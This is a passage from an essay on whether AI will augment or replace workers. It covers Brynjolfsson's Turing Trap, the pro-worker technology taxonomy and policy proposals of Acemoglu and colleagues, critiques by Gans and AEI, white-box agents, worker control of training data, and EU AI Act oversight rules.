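In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) describes a problem similar to Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. Workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, which makes it hard for them to improve their position. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but most people would depend on whoever controlled the technology.

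Brynjolfsson thinks three groups lean too far towards automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans show that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to give an existing task to a machine and measure the saving than to redesign the business. Legislators tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

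Taxes can lead a firm to automate a job even when automation uses more resources. Suppose a job costs $100 in wages or $110 in software, and taxes add 25% to the wages and 5% to the software. The firm then pays $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the software, so it automates the job.

The firm also ignores harm it doesn't pay for, such as the suffering of families and neighbours when people lose their jobs. Training has the opposite problem, because some of the benefit may go to a competitor that hires the trained staff without having paid to train them.

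Brynjolfsson adds that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. This is a good argument against machines that can only do existing work, but a weaker one against AI that makes discoveries, as models now do in mathematics.

### Five kinds of technology

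Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the economic case in the most detail in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise has a high market value only if somebody needs it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep people safe, but controllers earn about three and a half times as much because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

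Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear, because workers do more but the price of their work may fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
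| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Existing expertise loses value | No |
| Task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics and lighting that senses whether a room is occupied | Workers need new expertise | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Newcomers gain, and established experts may lose | Ambiguous |

A tool can therefore amplify a person's abilities without being pro-worker in this sense. Suppose a better tool lets electricians install twice as much cable per hour, and competition cuts the price per metre by 60%. Each electrician then earns 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as much per hour as before. The same could happen to the lawyer whose assistant helps her write twice as many briefs.

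New tasks avoid this problem because they raise demand for expertise that few people have yet. For example, nobody needed to know how to plan a fibre-optic network before fibre optics existed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. They credit new tasks, more than any other factor, with keeping automation from steadily shrinking labour's share of income.

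Even so, "unambiguously pro-worker" overstates the case for new tasks. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but the skills were easy to learn and the pay was low. New work also often goes to different people from those who lost the old work. After 1980, automation removed many factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was in professions that usually require a degree. In all these cases, the machines could not learn the new tasks themselves. If an AI system can learn a new specialty as soon as people invent it, the specialty may not stay scarce for long.

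### Where the market goes wrong

Acemoglu and colleagues ask why profit-seeking firms don't buy more pro-worker tools if these tools raise productivity. Their main explanation is that owners can gain from a tool even when it leaves society as a whole worse off.

Suppose a product earns a firm $10 million, of which the staff receive $4 million because nobody else knows how to make it. A tool that makes the staff replaceable lowers the total to $9.5 million and the staff's share to $2.5 million. The owners' share rises from $6 million to $7 million, so they buy the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Firms in conflict with a union have a similar reason to avoid technology that makes their workers more essential.

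The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups build what those companies might buy. Many researchers also regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed people at everything, as the field's highest goal. MIT Sloan quotes Acemoglu calling this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI". Some workers also resist new tools because they have to learn new skills to use them.

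These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much augmentation they prevent. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their view that firms neglect pro-worker AI as an informal assessment, and say that no authoritative estimates exist. In the abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

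They also assume that AGI is distant enough for investments in human expertise to produce benefits. The faster METR's time horizons grow, the riskier that assumption becomes. They reply, fairly, that planning only for a future with AGI would be foolish, but a tool that takes ten years to deliver its benefits needs a stronger defence than one that takes two.

### Nine directions for policy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for American policy.

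| Direction | Who would act | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Federal and state governments | Buy tools that support staff, and set payment rules for care by nurse practitioners and others who use AI |
| AI expertise in government | Federal government | Create a division that advises agencies and regulators |
| Research grants | Federal science funders | Pay for research on AI that improves people's decisions and learning |
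| Competition for excellence | Agencies that fund or buy technology | Offer prizes instead of contracts with fixed specifications |
| Taxes | Congress | Tax the hiring and training of people at the same marginal rate as equipment and software |
| Private competition | Antitrust authorities | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing |
| Worker voice | Unions, civil society groups and safety regulators | Give workers a say, and limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring |
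| "Expertise theft" | Legislators | Support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative work |
| Occupational licences | Legislators and licensing bodies | Let more kinds of workers do tasks now reserved for a few |

Governments have most influence where they already pay the bills. Public insurance covers about 43% of American health spending, and public money covers 92% of school spending. The US government has used this influence before. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties for hospitals, the share with electronic records rose from roughly 10% to nearly all in under a decade. Rewarding pro-worker AI would be harder because officials would have to decide which products count, whereas electronic records were easy to recognise.

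Acemoglu has since added other policies to the list, including subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising to weaken monopolies, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data. These appear in 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese version of his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. In it, he expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely over the next ten years.

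Taxing labour and software equally would remove one incentive to replace people, but it would not favour one kind of software over another. The lawyer's learning assistant is software too, so a higher tax on software would also raise its cost. The policy would help the lawyer mainly by making her cheaper to employ.

### The critics, and a tool for paralegals

The economist Joshua Gans objects that "pro-worker technology" is an unclear category. Such technology is supposed to give workers new capabilities and make expertise more valuable, but expertise becomes less scarce as more people acquire it. Gans points out that education has the same effect. Literate people did well when few others could read, and universal schooling removed that advantage, yet nobody says that schooling is bad for workers. He also complains that most of the nine policies are not obviously connected to a specific market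 failure.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, takes up his criticism in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). It argues that inventions affect jobs in ways planners can't foresee. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis. AEI also borrows Hayek's point that planners lack local knowledge, which Thinking Machines used against centralised AI.

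Suppose a tool lets paralegals defend tenants against eviction, which only lawyers could do before. Lawyers used to handle 100 cases a month at $300 each, earning $30,000. Paralegals with the tool charge $120, so total income from this work rises only if the lower price brings in more than 250 cases a month. With 150 cases, the paralegals earn $18,000, and with 300, they earn $36,000. Tenants gain either way, and the lawyers lose unless they find other work that pays as well.

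Acemoglu and colleagues would correctly call this tool expertise-levelling and therefore ambiguous. But an official can't decide from that label whether to subsidise the tool, because the answer depends on how many tenants will come forward at the new price. Gans is right about this. Officials will often find the definition hard to apply before a product has been on sale for years, though it isn't contradictory, since a technology can raise the demand for a skill as fast as it spreads the skill.

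The disagreement can last long after a technology is adopted, as it has with ride-hailing apps. AEI lists them among the benefits of GPS, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't count them as pro-worker, because the apps removed the need to know a city's streets and lowered drivers' pay. Average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the number of drivers rose by around 60%, but the counts in their notes, about 289,000 and 780,000, imply a rise of 170%. Drivers' combined earnings therefore grew relative to the average worker's pay, by roughly 30% on the lower figure or 120% on the higher. These changes were good for many newcomers but bad for people who had spent years learning the streets.

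AEI's alternative also relies on higher productivity eventually raising wages, which can take longer than a worker's career. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, long before new industries restored workers' share of income. A government also can't stay out of the paralegal case, because licensing rules already determine who may represent a tenant. Loosening those rules would fit AEI's call for competitive markets, but it would fit less well with a programme for pro-worker AI because it encourages a kind of technology that Acemoglu and colleagues call ambiguous. Gans remarks, for example, that doctors wouldn't see the end of medical licensing as favouring them.

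Of the nine policies, this criticism applies more to prizes and purchasing rules, which require somebody to decide which tools are pro-worker, than to equal taxes and merger control. Brynjolfsson had already acknowledged in a footnote that it can be hard in practice to tell technologies that complement workers from those that replace them, so he prefers broad tax and training incentives to mandates for particular technologies. The tax gap and the unpaid costs of job loss are part of the answer to Gans's question about what the market prices wrongly, but they do not show how much difference correcting them would make.

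### An agenda for researchers and buyers

Computer scientists, as well as governments, could change what gets built. In their essay *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that computer science lacks a clear research programme for AI that collaborates with people. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think computer science gives it too much attention, partly because of the field's culture.

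One of their research problems is to build "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainty while they work. Most agents today are black boxes that developers judge by their final output. Such an agent gives the lawyer a finished brief to accept or reject, whereas a white-box agent might show her that it had assumed the tenant received proper notice, so she could correct the assumption before the agent built an argument on it.

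Unger and Narayanan imagine a world in which open-source software never existed and developers trained coding agents to produce finished programs in machine code that people can't read. They think programmers there would feel replaced instead of amplified, because they could not inspect or edit the result. Real coding agents write source code because public repositories contain so much of it, along with a record of each revision. Law and medicine have no comparable public record of how people reach their results.

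Visible steps take time to read, and a plausible list could mislead the lawyer if it doesn't match what the agent did. A programmer can run source code to see whether it works, but a lawyer has to test an argument in front of a judge.

Another problem is slow responses. Unger and Narayanan write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating to him rather than having a conversation. Licklider had the same complaint about the computers of 1960. Thinking Machines Lab is already building models that can be interrupted.

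Unger and Narayanan favour a bottom-up, market-driven approach to redirecting AI. They say that a small but growing number of businesses are interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. This approach avoids most of AEI's objections, because buyers, not officials, judge the tools. But it works only where the buyer benefits from more capable staff. An owner who gains by making staff replaceable would still buy the black box, even if the white box did better work.

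### Records that can train a replacement

White-box agents need process traces, which are records of the steps, revisions and dead ends behind a piece of work. A company that wants to replace the worker needs the same records. This conflict is especially serious for a learning assistant, because the assistant is itself a record of its user's work.

Unger and Narayanan describe "a quiet gold rush" for such data. They name Mercor, a company dedicated to collecting it, and link to an April 2026 TechCrunch report that Meta would record employees' keystrokes to train its AI models. In their interpretation, Meta aims to replace those employees, though they acknowledge that similar data could also help build agents that collaborate.

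Even a tool that Acemoglu and colleagues present as pro-worker relies on such records. The energy company Schneider Electric has an assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faults by matching them to a database of earlier problems. Experienced electricians documented most of those problems. Engineers using the assistant reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. But the database also gives the veterans' knowledge to less experienced colleagues, who may then compete with them.

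The same software can support or control people. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides custodial workers through cleaning jobs, with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar and differ in what their owners intend. Empowerment Companion uses computer vision to confirm that each job is finished, so an employer could turn it into a monitoring system with few changes.

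Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over how others use their expertise. They observe that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, and compare today's rules to those in the early years of online music piracy. Ownership matters because, in Brynjolfsson's account of power, an employer has to keep paying for knowledge that only a person holds, but can own and sell what a machine has learned.

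A right over expertise is harder to define. Gans takes the proposal to mean stronger copyright enforcement, but that would do little for most employees, because employers in many countries own what their staff write at work. The lawyer's corrections also mix her judgment with her client's secrets and the firm's documents, so she, the client and the firm could all have a claim to them.

A right to refuse or to charge a fee may be worth little to one person acting alone. Suppose 40 lawyers do similar work and a model needs the records of any five. If one lawyer refuses, the firm can ask the others, so each has a reason to accept a low price before somebody else does. Acemoglu's market for expert data would have this problem wherever experts are interchangeable. A union that bargained for all 40 could demand a higher price, or let the firm use the records for assistants but not for agents that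 work alone.

A limit on how a firm may use the records is easier to enforce when each person's records stay separate. If the assistant keeps the lawyer's corrections as notes in her own account, the firm can exclude them from other training and delete them when she leaves. But if the firm trains a shared model on everyone's corrections, it can't easily remove hers later. A rule about where an assistant stores what it learns might therefore protect her better than a general right of ownership, though her colleagues would no longer benefit from what she taught it.

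### What European law requires

Existing law deals mainly with supervision of AI, and the best-known rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, organisations that use these systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

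These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
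- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, defines human oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or to overrule an algorithm's decision. He warns that many people treat it as a cure-all.

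Even good oversight has a different purpose from amplification. Suppose a recruiter reviews 200 rejections a day from a system that screens job applications. She understands the system's limits, can reverse any decision, and has an average of 2.4 minutes for each one in an eight-hour day. Her reviews might protect some applicants, but they don't help her understand candidates better or find good ones she would have missed, and deskilling could eventually weaken her oversight too.

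Adding a person to such a system is not enough because, Autor and Manyika argue, a tool can automate a task or collaborate on it but can't do both at once. Article 14 would allow an automated screening tool, but it would also allow a collaborative one, which might let the recruiter set out what the job requires, then show her applicants whose unusual experience met those requirements.

Article 4 is the part of the Act that comes closest to supporting people's own abilities. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills to make informed decisions about using AI. The 2026 amendment requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, because lawmakers concluded that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small firms.
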